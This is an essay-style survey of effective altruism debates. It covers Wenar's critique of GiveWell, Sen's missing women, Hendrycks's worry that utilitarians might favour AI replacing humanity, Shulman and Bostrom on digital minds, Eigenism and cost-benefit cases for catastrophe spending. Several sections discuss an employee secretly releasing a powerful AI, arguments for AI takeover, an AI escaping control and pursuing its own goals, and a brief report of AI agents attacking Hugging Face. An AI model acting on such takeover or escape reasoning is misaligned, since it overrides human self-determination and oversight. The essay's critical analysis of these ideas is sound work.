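Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, accuses effective altruists of miscounting even where their method should work best. In "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", which WIRED published in March 2024, he argued that aid has harmful side effects and that GiveWell's headline figures leave them out. His examples include people using bednets for fishing and robbers attacking places where charities hand out money. He wanted GiveWell to report the deaths its charities might cause alongside the lives they save. Crary (2024) cites him to support her complaint that human lives are more complicated than effective altruists suggest. She says aid experts already knew that a successful trial doesn't guarantee a programme will work in real life.

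GiveWell replied in a forum discussion of the article, *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*. It said it does consider possible side effects, most of Wenar's information was available on its website, and parts of the article were misleading or inaccurate. Other readers then examined his examples.

One of these was a violent attack at a charity's facility. GiveWell had described it in its detailed write-up but had not subtracted the deaths from its estimate of lives saved. A commenter calculated that doing so would raise the cost of saving a life from $4,559 to $4,776. The commenter wrote of two deaths for every $100,000 donated, but the calculation subtracts only one. At $4,559 each, $100,000 saves about 21.9 lives; subtracting one death raises the cost to $4,776 per life, and subtracting two raises it to about $5,016. Wenar was right that the headline figure left these deaths out,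 but including them would raise the cost by only 5 or 10%. Doubling it would take about 11 deaths per $100,000. The commenter also thought it wrong to hold a charity responsible for a crime committed against it, in a region where violent crime was already common.

Some bed nets do end up being used for fishing, a problem GiveWell discussed in 2015, nine years before Wenar's article. Those nets don't protect anyone from malaria, but surveys of how many nets hang over beds already account for this. Damage to fish stocks is a separate harm that researchers would find much harder to express as a number of lives.

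Wenar's best example comes from *What We Owe the Future*, where MacAskill told readers that giving $3,000 to the Clean Air Task Force, a lobbying group, could cut carbon emissions by 3,000 tonnes a year. Wenar traced this figure to a report whose author had combined interviews with his own best guesses, using a method he was "not completely confident" in. Many readers saw the precise figure but never saw these doubts. A commenter who works on climate thought MacAskill deserved the criticism. Another defended later research by the organisation behind the report, but agreed that MacAskill should not have used the report as his main evidence and recalled advising against it.

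Several effective altruists accepted this broader point about precision. One had made it more politely in a contest GiveWell ran for its critics, describing the problem as "all fur coat and no knickers". But *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* argues that a reader could accept everything Wenar says about the charities and still think they do far more good than harm. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) described Wenar's article as one of two "mighty takedowns" of the movement, but he also called a critical reply by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew "rather sensible".

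Wenar later addressed young members of the movement in his *Open Letter to Young EAs*. One commenter complained that he asks people to imagine vividly the harm they might do by acting, but not the likelier harm of doing nothing. If his articles persuade people to stop donating, more children may die of malaria. The objection is fair, since Wenar wants others to count side effects and his own advice has them too. Another commenter found the letter useful anyway, because people who reason in abstractions can lose track of things they already know.

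The same readers discussed who deserves credit for the lives that charities save. Suppose a donor pays for nets, a nurse distributes them, and ten children live who would have died if either had not helped. The donor and the nurse can each truthfully say that without them, ten more children would have died. But if both add ten lives to their totals, together they will count twenty. Wenar's critics thought his account of this was confused, but they agreed that people who work together should sometimes ask what they achieved as a group.

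### Missing women

Defenders of counting can point to neglect that nobody would have noticed without numbers. Srinivasan's review gives a simple example. Training a guide dog and its owner cost £32,400, or roughly $50,000 at the time. MacAskill estimated that $3,400 spent on bednets would save a life, so the price of one dog could save about 14 people. A donor to the guide-dog charity can meet the man whose life she has changed, but she could never meet the 14 people saved by bednets, because nobody can tell who would have died without the nets. But most donors already know that malaria kills children, so they learn only the size of the difference from this calculation.

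In 1990 the economist Amartya Sen used population counts to draw attention to millions of missing women, whose absence had gone largely unnoticed. Europe and North America had about 105 women for every 100 men, because women tend to live longer when they receive similar care to men. China, South Asia and West Asia had only about 94. At the Western ratio, they would have had 11 more women for every 100 men, and Sen estimated that about 50 million women were missing in China alone and more than 100 million altogether. The demographer Ansley Coale instead used the ratios expected from these countries' own birth and death rates, and put the total nearer 60 million.

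The women were missing largely because families gave girls less medical care, and sometimes less food, than boys. A doctor might see one girl who arrived at the hospital too late, and her parents might have loved her and believed they did what they could. Neither the doctor nor the parents could tell from her case that the same thing was happening in millions of other families.

Asking the women might not have helped much. Sen often cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect so little that they no longer complained, not that they were healthier. Even a very sympathetic listener could have concluded that the men needed more help.

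Sen's figures alone couldn't explain the gap. In 2005 the economist Emily Oster argued that hepatitis B accounted for almost half of it, because infected parents seemed to have more sons. Later data didn't support this, and in 2008 she published a paper saying that hepatitis B did not explain China's shortage of women. Sen had looked for explanations in how people lived. He noticed that Punjab, one of India's richest states, had only 86 women for every 100 men, while much poorer Kerala had 103. To explain the difference, he looked to Kerala's history, including its early support for girls' schooling and a tradition in some communities of passing property down through women.

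## Does impartial concern for welfare put humanity at risk?

When Amartya Sen counted the missing women, he gave a girl's life the same weight as a boy's. Total utilitarians extend this equal concern to every being that can feel, including animals and perhaps some future AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks including AI could be disastrous. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* appeared in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy AI systems. Unlike Shyam Sankar, he agrees with effective altruists that AI could soon be able to kill everyone.

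### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks begins with impartiality between species. If an AI can feel pleasure, a total utilitarian counts that pleasure as much as an equal pleasure in a human. Nobody has shown that any AI can feel, but Hendrycks says there is early evidence of models behaving as if they can.

Hendrycks then supposes that AI systems could produce far more wellbeing than people from the same resources. For example, if the energy one person uses in a year gives her 10 units of wellbeing, and the same energy could run 1,000 digital minds with 10 units each, the totals are 10 and 10,000. A utilitarian could then always raise the sum by moving energy from people to machines. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require them to sacrifice everything.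 Hendrycks thinks AI could turn this thought experiment into a real choice.

In his argument, someone could put humanity at risk without wanting anyone dead. He imagines that the public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Some utilitarians would call this "lock-in", because it might permanently rule out a much happier future. Suppose an employee values the future with humans in charge at 1. She thinks secretly releasing a powerful AI would have a 50% chance of producing a future worth 1,000 and a 50% chance of losing everything. Releasing it has an expected value of 500, so a strict maximiser would do it.

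The reasoning is valid, and it resembles Sam Bankman-Fried's willingness to bet the Earth. But it is dangerous only if AI can have this much wellbeing, an AI that escaped human control would probably have it, and people at the companies would act on such a calculation.

### Who wants AI to replace us?

Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did. Some prominent people in technology have come close to saying this. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger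 told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity.

Émile Torres objects to the word "successionism" and uses "pro-extinctionism" instead. "Succession" does suggest a peaceful handover, whereas the people AI replaced might all be dead. But the usual definition of successionism includes people who would merely tolerate extinction, and "pro-extinctionism" describes them poorly.

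Hendrycks classes Page and Sutton with the accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use in the universe. Neither was arguing from total wellbeing. He considers utilitarians more dangerous, partly because they sound compassionate and partly because he thinks there are more of them in the industry. His figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior to us, and about 5% because they think AI would be fitter to survive.

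These figures are Critch's impressions, not survey results. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a 2024 post, he wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seemed to accept causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. If the two newer groups don't overlap, they total 15%, above his earlier range. People with strong views about extinction may also be more likely to discuss it with Critch, who has studied it for years.

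Hendrycks also assumes that the 10% are utilitarians. Someone who doesn't want to maximise anything might still think AI morally superior because it would never lie or start a war. Critch's 2024 post names several attitudes that lead people to accept replacement, including selfishness, short-sightedness, anger at humanity, love for an AI companion and a habit of seeing AI systems as our children. The attitude he names that is closest to utilitarianism is a willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future.

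Jan Kulveit suggests a further explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He thinks an idea can spread because it relieves a tension people feel, whether or not it is true. An engineer who fears that his work will end humanity might feel less troubled if he thought of AI as our rightful heir.

Hendrycks's evidence about the companies is mostly about personal connections. He points out that many people shaping AI's values have roots in effective altruism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared a house in 2016 with GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. This shows that effective altruists have had access to people with power over AI, but not what any of them would do in Hendrycks's scenario, and he admits that perhaps none would endorse extinction. About half the effective altruists in the 2017 survey leaned towards utilitarianism, but the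 survey covered the movement, not the staff of AI companies.

Hendrycks has better evidence that some writers would consider giving AI control. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy, which makes the remark much less alarming.

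Some effective altruists also define the future they want to protect without mentioning humans. *Discussion Thread*, from a debate week on the EA Forum, defines "our" future in a footnote as that of intelligent life from Earth, because the futures with most of the expected value are probably ones in which digital minds count morally and live well. Hendrycks similarly reports that people at Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. If humans died out but happy AI systems survived, that would be a catastrophe of the second kind but perhaps not of the first.

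Hendrycks concludes that utilitarians are an "insider threat", and that the US government might eventually block their influence at AI companies. Officials would then have to judge employees by their moral beliefs, on evidence no better than this. A rule that nobody may release a powerful model alone would stop a utilitarian and a foreign spy equally well, without anyone having to examine their beliefs.

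### Sharing the world with digital minds

Hendrycks takes much of his case about utilitarian priorities from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a draft by two philosophers at the Oxford institute, Shulman and Bostrom (2020). They describe "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They chose this term over "utility monster", which they thought was pejorative and potentially offensive. Hendrycks sees the change as an attempt to make the idea more palatable.

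"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds might surpass humans in welfare. Copying a program is quick, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. They might also need less energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. A mind on fast hardware might have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

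Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because an animal can lose its whole future within moments in a fire, but no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could make its pleasures as strong as our worst pains.

These nine ways don't all lead to a utility monster. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one being whose gains outweigh ours and many beings whose combined gains do. A million digital minds with ordinary lives would be more like a million refugees, to whom many of us would feel we owed something even if it meant some sacrifice, than like a monster. People who reject adding up welfare across individuals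 can also treat the two cases differently.

It is also unclear whether anyone will build individual super-beneficiaries soon. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how much of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Many doubted that such minds could emerge so quickly, and some saw little commercial reason to make them. A company can sell an AI that writes good software, but few customers would buy one just because it is extremely happy.

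Shulman and Bostrom do write the sentence Hendrycks would most want to find. From "a simple utilitarian perspective", they say, once super-beneficiaries exist we ought to give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". But they present this as what a simple theory implies, and immediately add that many ethical views reject it. They then compare three policies:

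| Policy | Share for super-beneficiaries | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

They favour making C more likely and A and B less likely. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For ordinary human purposes, they think C may also be at least 90% as good as A, because advanced technology would make the total far larger than it is now.

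Hendrycks reports the split correctly and calls it a compromise, but he leaves out the 90%. He says AI would get the cosmos while humans "live in a terrarium". A share of 0.01% would be ruinous today, leaving each person less than two dollars a year. But 0.01% of the sun's output is about 200,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People with that much energy would be far richer than we are, though they might resent having so little control over the rest.

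Hendrycks also infers that utilitarians would almost certainly choose AI over humans if they couldn't have both. This is right about strict total utilitarians, since B is far better than A on their theory. It is less clearly right about Shulman and Bostrom, who recommend the compromise partly in case they are wrong about morality. In *The Precipice*, a forum discussion of existential risk, one participant insists that Bostrom "isn't even a consequentialist, let alone a utilitarian".

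A more serious weakness of the compromise, which Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, is that humans would have to trust vastly more numerous and capable beings to leave them their 0.01%. One of Shulman and Bostrom's suggestions is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the agreement. If the designers got those minds' motives slightly wrong, no human army could enforce the agreement. Even without a war, applying familiar principles to digital minds could ruin us. If digital minds multiplied quickly and each had an equal claim to a basic income, the payments would soon fall below what a human needs to live. They could also change the property laws if each had a vote.

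### Replies to Hendrycks

A member who had earlier complained about unfair stereotypes of effective altruists shared Hendrycks's essay on the EA Forum as an example of a fair one. In the discussion that followed, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, several people disputed how fair it was.

One commenter said the essay gives the impression that effective altruists would be happy for AI to replace humanity, when in practice they are concerned about extinction, "almost obsessively so". The record supports the commenter. Effective altruists have funded research on pandemics and AI safety for years, and *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a forum post that questions the goal, says that preventing extinction is commonly the community's first priority. Torres and Sankar both criticise the movement for caring too much about extinction.

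This reply is good evidence about what effective altruists want now, when an early extinction would leave neither people nor happy machines, but weaker evidence about what they would want in Hendrycks's scenario, where human survival and total wellbeing conflict. A utilitarian who protects humanity mainly because it could bring about a wonderful future might stop protecting it if she found a better way to bring that future about. But many of her colleagues may be working to save humanity simply because they love it, which their official theory doesn't require.

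Another commenter argued that successionism is a bad reason to rush to build superintelligence. An AI that escapes its makers' control would pursue whatever goals it had, and those are unlikely to include anyone's wellbeing. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that such an AI could make the future worthless. In the example of the employee, the case for releasing the AI depended on a 50% chance of a future worth 1,000. If she thought the chance was only one in 10,000, releasing it would have an expected value of 0.1, less than the human future's value of 1, so she should leave humans in charge.

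This is the strongest practical reply, because it gives even a committed successionist a reason to want AI safety. But someone in the same discussion pointed out that an AI aiming to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed and also wipe us out. And if the employee valued the happy future at a billion instead of 1,000, a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough for her to release the AI. So this reply protects us from utilitarians who limit the influence of tiny chances, but perhaps not from fanatical ones.

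A commenter also complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. The comparison is a good warning against trusting our reactions when we have something to lose. But we can check the reaction against slavery by asking the enslaved, who had every reason to condemn it. If we asked everyone affected by a plan to replace humanity, eight billion people would object, and the digital minds who would benefit don't exist yet.

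Impartiality alone doesn't imply that humanity should be replaced. It requires us to care as much about an AI's pain, if it has any, as about the same pain in a child. A person can accept this and still think it wrong to kill anyone, human or digital, to make room for someone happier. She can also agree with Ben Bramble that we have no duty to create happy beings. A utilitarian reaches Hendrycks's conclusion only by also believing that total welfare is all that matters and that possible minds count as much as living people. Hendrycks calls the danger "species impartiality", but most of it comes from these additional beliefs.

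### Eigenism

Hendrycks wants to replace impartiality with a theory of his own. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each of us should care about others in proportion to how much of our own identity they carry. He thinks of identity as a pattern of memories, values and relationships that is densest in ourselves but continues in our families and friends. To judge an outcome, a person multiplies everyone's wellbeing by their connectedness to her and adds up the results:

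value to a person = sum of (connectedness × wellbeing), over every being

An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same. Hendrycks looks for a measure in between, and the one he prefers divides a person's pattern into pieces of information and splits the credit for each piece among all who carry it. Suppose a woman's pattern has ten equal pieces. She alone carries six, shares three with her husband, and shares the last, her language, with a billion others. Her connectedness to herself is (6 + 1.5) ÷ 10 = 0.75, and her husband's is 0.15. The other speakers have about 0.1 between them, or one ten-billionth each.

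So she may save her husband before a stranger, and Hendrycks says she needs no special excuse. He also thinks the theory explains why a mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an ecstatic AI. The mayor is responsible for the community's shared pattern of laws, memories and trust, and the AI has almost no part in it. Connectedness also fades over time, so people a million years from now would count for very little, which would remove most of the enormous numbers from longtermist arguments.

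The trouble begins when Hendrycks estimates the weights for a typical person. Some of his figures, with the total for each group, are:

| Who | How many | Connectedness of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 1 | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 1 | 0.093 |
| Close AI companion, if it can feel | 1 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 1 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 1 | 0.0038 |
| Strangers from the same culture | 300 million | 0.0022 |
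| Foreign strangers | 7.8 billion | 0.0049 |

A commenter on the EA Forum noticed that the dog has about three-quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers together, and called this "actually repugnant". The dog even outweighs all 300 million strangers from its owner's own culture combined. Under the formula, if he could spare either the dog or all of them the same pain, he should choose the dog.

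Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative and says some of the inputs are informed guesses. He adds that we have other strong reasons not to harm strangers, since everyone benefits from living in a society that condemns cruelty. But better guesses are unlikely to solve the problem. By his figures, the dog counts for about six billion times as much as one foreign stranger. This is mainly because his formula divides the credit for whatever people have in common among the billions who share it, so each person counts for less as that number grows.

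Even more strangely, a theory meant to stop people from choosing machines over humanity gives the AI companion about ten times the weight of all 8.1 billion strangers combined. Shulman and Bostrom had foreseen this difficulty when they considered giving priority to beings who are closely integrated into our lives. They warned that we might be more closely tied to an AI assistant than to people on the other side of the globe.

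Hendrycks thinks such ties could make AI safer, an approach he calls "identity engineering". He hopes that an AI with years of private history with one person would protect her as part of itself. If millions of AI systems each had a human companion, an attack on humanity would be an attack on all of them. But an AI that weighted people by such ties would care a great deal about its companion and hardly at all about her neighbours. It might help her rob them, unless it also cared about strangers for some other reason.

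Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, objects to the whole basis of the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He argues that a father should help his daughter for her own sake, not because she carries part of him. On Hendrycks's view, the father ought to save a stranger's child from a burning building instead of his daughter if the stranger's child were more like him. Creating a million more copies of a man being tortured would also hardly matter, since the copies would share a single weight. Adelstein is one of the utilitarians Hendrycks later criticised, so he is hardly neutral, but these objections don't depend on utilitarianism.

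Eigenism does block one route to replacement. Suppose a billion people each have a wellbeing of 10, and a tenth of their community's pattern is general knowledge that any AI could learn from their writing. The community's connectedness adds up to 1, so its value is 10. Now add a hundred trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each. A utilitarian would welcome them because the total is so large. On Hendrycks's formula, the newcomers take nearly all the credit for the general knowledge, and the value falls:

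0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1

Bentham's Bulldog points out that the same formula gives an odd result for unhappy communities. If everyone's wellbeing is −10, adding a vast number of people at −5 raises the value from −10 to −9.5, even though all the new lives are miserable.

More importantly, Hendrycks's original worry was about blissful AI. If the newcomers are AIs with a wellbeing of 1,000, the value rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109. If they then replaced the humans, it would still be 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, ten times what it was before they arrived. Hendrycks could answer that an AI would carry much less than a tenth of what makes a community itself. If it carried a thousandth, replacement would be an improvement only if AI had more than 1,000 times our wellbeing. That makes replacement harder to justify, but the theory would still favor it if AI wellbeing were high enough.

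### Loyalty to one's own species

In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans without relying on any formula. Peter Singer and others had compared this preference to racism and called it speciesism. Williams thought the comparison failed because people accept "she's a human being" as a reason to pull a stranger out of a river, without asking why it matters. "He's white" hardly sounds like a reason at all, so racists usually feel they have to offer a further one, such as a false claim about intelligence.

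Williams also denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans could turn out to be unimportant. In his view, things matter to somebody, and our own values are the only ones we have to start from. This doesn't permit cruelty to animals, since concern for them is one of those values. But he thought there is no neutral judge to whom we could be required to justify our existence.

Williams ended with a story about benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to manage the Earth, study us carefully, and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might accept the aliens' reasoning, and Williams thought the only question left to ask those humans would be "Which side are you on?"

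Singer answered that people have often asked this question in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, where it makes anyone who stops to think about justice look like a traitor. He holds that a being's species, like its race, does not determine how much its suffering matters. Shulman and Bostrom share this worry and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whether they are made of cells or silicon.

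Singer's answer is convincing about how we should treat other beings. If a digital mind could suffer, "it isn't human" would be a poor excuse for tormenting it. But his answer is less convincing about whether humans must agree to be replaced. A small nation would not be racist for refusing to die out so that a happier people could have its land. Its members could fully respect the other people's interests and still think nobody is entitled to demand this of them. Humans could likewise refuse to be replaced by AI without claiming to be superior.

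### Who should decide?

In November 2026, Connor Williams called for humanists to lead, and Ruxandra Teslo made an argument about self-determination. Self-determination is a reason to resist replacement that doesn't depend on who would be happier. Adelstein wants to give reflective AI systems control because they are more likely to be right about morality. But residents want a vote on the road past their houses even if the planners have already found the best route, and humanity has at least as good a claim to decide whether it continues.

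The argument also explains what is most disturbing about Hendrycks's imaginary employee. Even if she were right that releasing the AI would produce a better world, she would be overruling everyone else on a decision that concerned them all. A utilitarian can also condemn her, because people who trust their own calculations this much usually do harm. But that objection weakens as her forecasts improve, while the residents' complaint stays the same.

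Self-determination doesn't favour humans in every case. If people create digital minds with their own plans, those minds could claim a say in their future too, and Shulman and Bostrom's problem of the outnumbered voters would return. People can avoid some of that conflict by deciding together, before they build such minds, whether they want to share the world with them.

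## How has the dispute changed the way priorities are presented and funded?

Philanthropists can spend their own money on the far future without asking anyone, but longtermists who want governments to reduce the risk from AI need an argument that also persuades people who aren't longtermists. Governments spend their citizens' money, and most citizens care much more about themselves and their children than about people who might live in a million years.

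### Counting only people alive now

Longtermists usually multiply a small cut in the risk of extinction by the number of people who could ever live. They could multiply it by the number alive today instead. Suppose a catastrophe might kill all 340 million Americans, and a programme lowers the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves:

0.001 × 340 million = 340,000 lives

If the government values each life at $13 million, the programme is worth about $4.4 trillion.

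American agencies already use figures like this when they write safety rules. They base the figures on how much people will pay to avoid a small risk, or how much people want in return for accepting one. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,180 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they want $11.8 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that amount as its main figure for 2021.

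*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by the philosophers Shulman and Thornley, applies this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, using more cautious figures. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

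They propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety, that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the department's lowest figure of $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Then they assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount it by 7% a year:

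$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package still passes easily, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has measured this, and Shulman and Thornley defend it as a judgement by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the true risk per decade were only 0.1%, the package would have to remove more than 60% of it to break even.

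They have better evidence about pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious figures, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe this decade by only about 1 in 65,000. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that the estimate rests on personal judgement.

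Both arguments also depend on AI being dangerous, which David Thorstad disputes. Many people fear AI because power would help a system achieve almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve most of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to want power so much that it would permanently disempower everyone to get it, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to show that AI would want it that much. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system may answer well in conversation and still behave badly when carrying out a task, as OpenAI's agents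 did when they attacked Hugging Face.

The argument from present lives still puts a price on life, so the people in Ghana and Kenya who refused to trade a child for cash would probably dislike it too. But it answers Shyam Sankar's complaint about loyalty, because the calculation counts only Americans. Shulman and Thornley say that foreigners' lives matter morally and that counting them would strengthen the case.

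They also explain why governments can't use the usual longtermist argument. A government that considered the loss of all future generations overwhelmingly bad would have reason to cut pensions, medical care, parks, art and sport to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Some longtermists deny that their view is so demanding, because a person can think it especially bad for one generation to end humanity without thinking that preventing this justifies any sacrifice. But they then have to say how much sacrifice it does justify, and officials can at least get an answer to that from cost-benefit analysis.

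Shulman and Thornley think future generations would lose little if governments followed that answer, because the best measures are also good value for people alive now and each further measure achieves less. For example, if an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and an escape has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the total risk is 1%. Halving one of those chances lowers the risk to 0.5%, and halving the other as well lowers it to 0.25%, so the second measure reduces the risk by half as much as the first.

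A few projects, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for people now. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would come to $1.65 billion a year. The two ask longtermists not to press governments for more than citizens would pay for, even in private, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens' preferences.

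### Alexander's advice and MacAskill's reply

Scott Alexander had already recommended changing the public argument. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a forum post of April 2022, he complained that effective altruists were asking people to care about descendants in the year 30,000 when they could simply say that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He cited a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. He thought philosophers motivated by the far future should keep saying so, but everyone else should talk about existential risk. One of his reasons was to prevent accusations that the movement lacked empathy for people who are suffering now, so criticism did influence his advice. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, from the same year, also argued that existential risk seems important without any big philosophical ideas.

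Alexander thought the two ways of arguing rarely lead to different decisions in practice, and he had to invent an example in which they do. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only living people has no preference. A longtermist, who also counts future people, would choose the chance to prevent the war.

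A few months later, MacAskill agreed in the comments that a sane world would do far more about these risks even if people cared only about the next 20 years, but he was nervous about campaigning for anything other than what he fundamentally believed. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, and many more chickens than cows die for the same amount of meat. Likewise, someone who worries about AI only for her own sake might decide its benefits are worth the risk and want companies to build it faster.

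To illustrate his worry, suppose a new AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of doubling the years that everyone alive has left. On average, people would have 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 times as many years left. Someone who goes by expected value and counts only living people should switch it on, while someone who also counts later generations would rather wait until it is safer, because extinction would prevent all of those generations from existing. Many living people would also choose to wait, since they could have the benefits later, but an 85-year-old might not. So the two arguments can lead to different conclusions about how fast companies should build AI, which is a real decision.

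### What the public makes of it

MacAskill also doubted that Alexander's version was more persuasive. He reported that the research group Rethink Priorities had tested messages on educated members of the public, who responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the three most successful messages was about ensuring a good future for our children's children and their children. People preferred the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" to "existential risk". When Rethink asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last. MacAskill didn't think this showed much, and the tests took place before ChatGPT, so people might answer differently now.

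Other surveys suggest that people can be brought to care about the far future. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, which asked whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. Only 23% said yes. This rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These answers don't show that people would accept a tax to protect the far future, though, and the last group had to assume that the future would go well.

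Psychologists have also studied whether people trust someone who calculates in a moral dilemma. In five studies published in 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett described to participants people who either approved or disapproved of killing one person to save several. Participants rated those who disapproved as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in economic games. Participants knew almost nothing else about these people, so the effect might be smaller among friends or colleagues.

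But utilitarians are unusual in two ways. They may be willing to harm one person to help several, and they want to help strangers as much as friends and family. In 2018 Everett and other colleagues tested how people react to each trait separately. Participants distrusted people who approved of the harm, whatever the relationship. They also preferred friends and spouses who put those close to them first, but had no such preference for political leaders.

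During the pandemic a much larger team, again led by Everett, asked nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders who faced dilemmas over COVID-19. Leaders lost trust if they accepted harm to some people for the sake of a greater number, but gained it if they wanted medicine to go wherever it would do the most good, even abroad. These results suggest that effective altruists have little need to hide their concern for distant strangers, and more reason to worry about being suspected of willingness to sacrifice someone for the greater total. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud did much to encourage that suspicion.

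### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had its own reasons for not trusting a single calculation when it was deciding in 2016 how to divide its money between people, animals and the far future. Its co-founder explained them in *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016), which proposed putting significant resources behind each worldview the organisation found plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

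His main example compared GiveWell's top charity, which could save a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns against caging hens, which seemed to achieve the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. If a hen's year counts as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it counts for a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much, and if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that hens count equally, and went by expected value, would give all their money to the campaigns.

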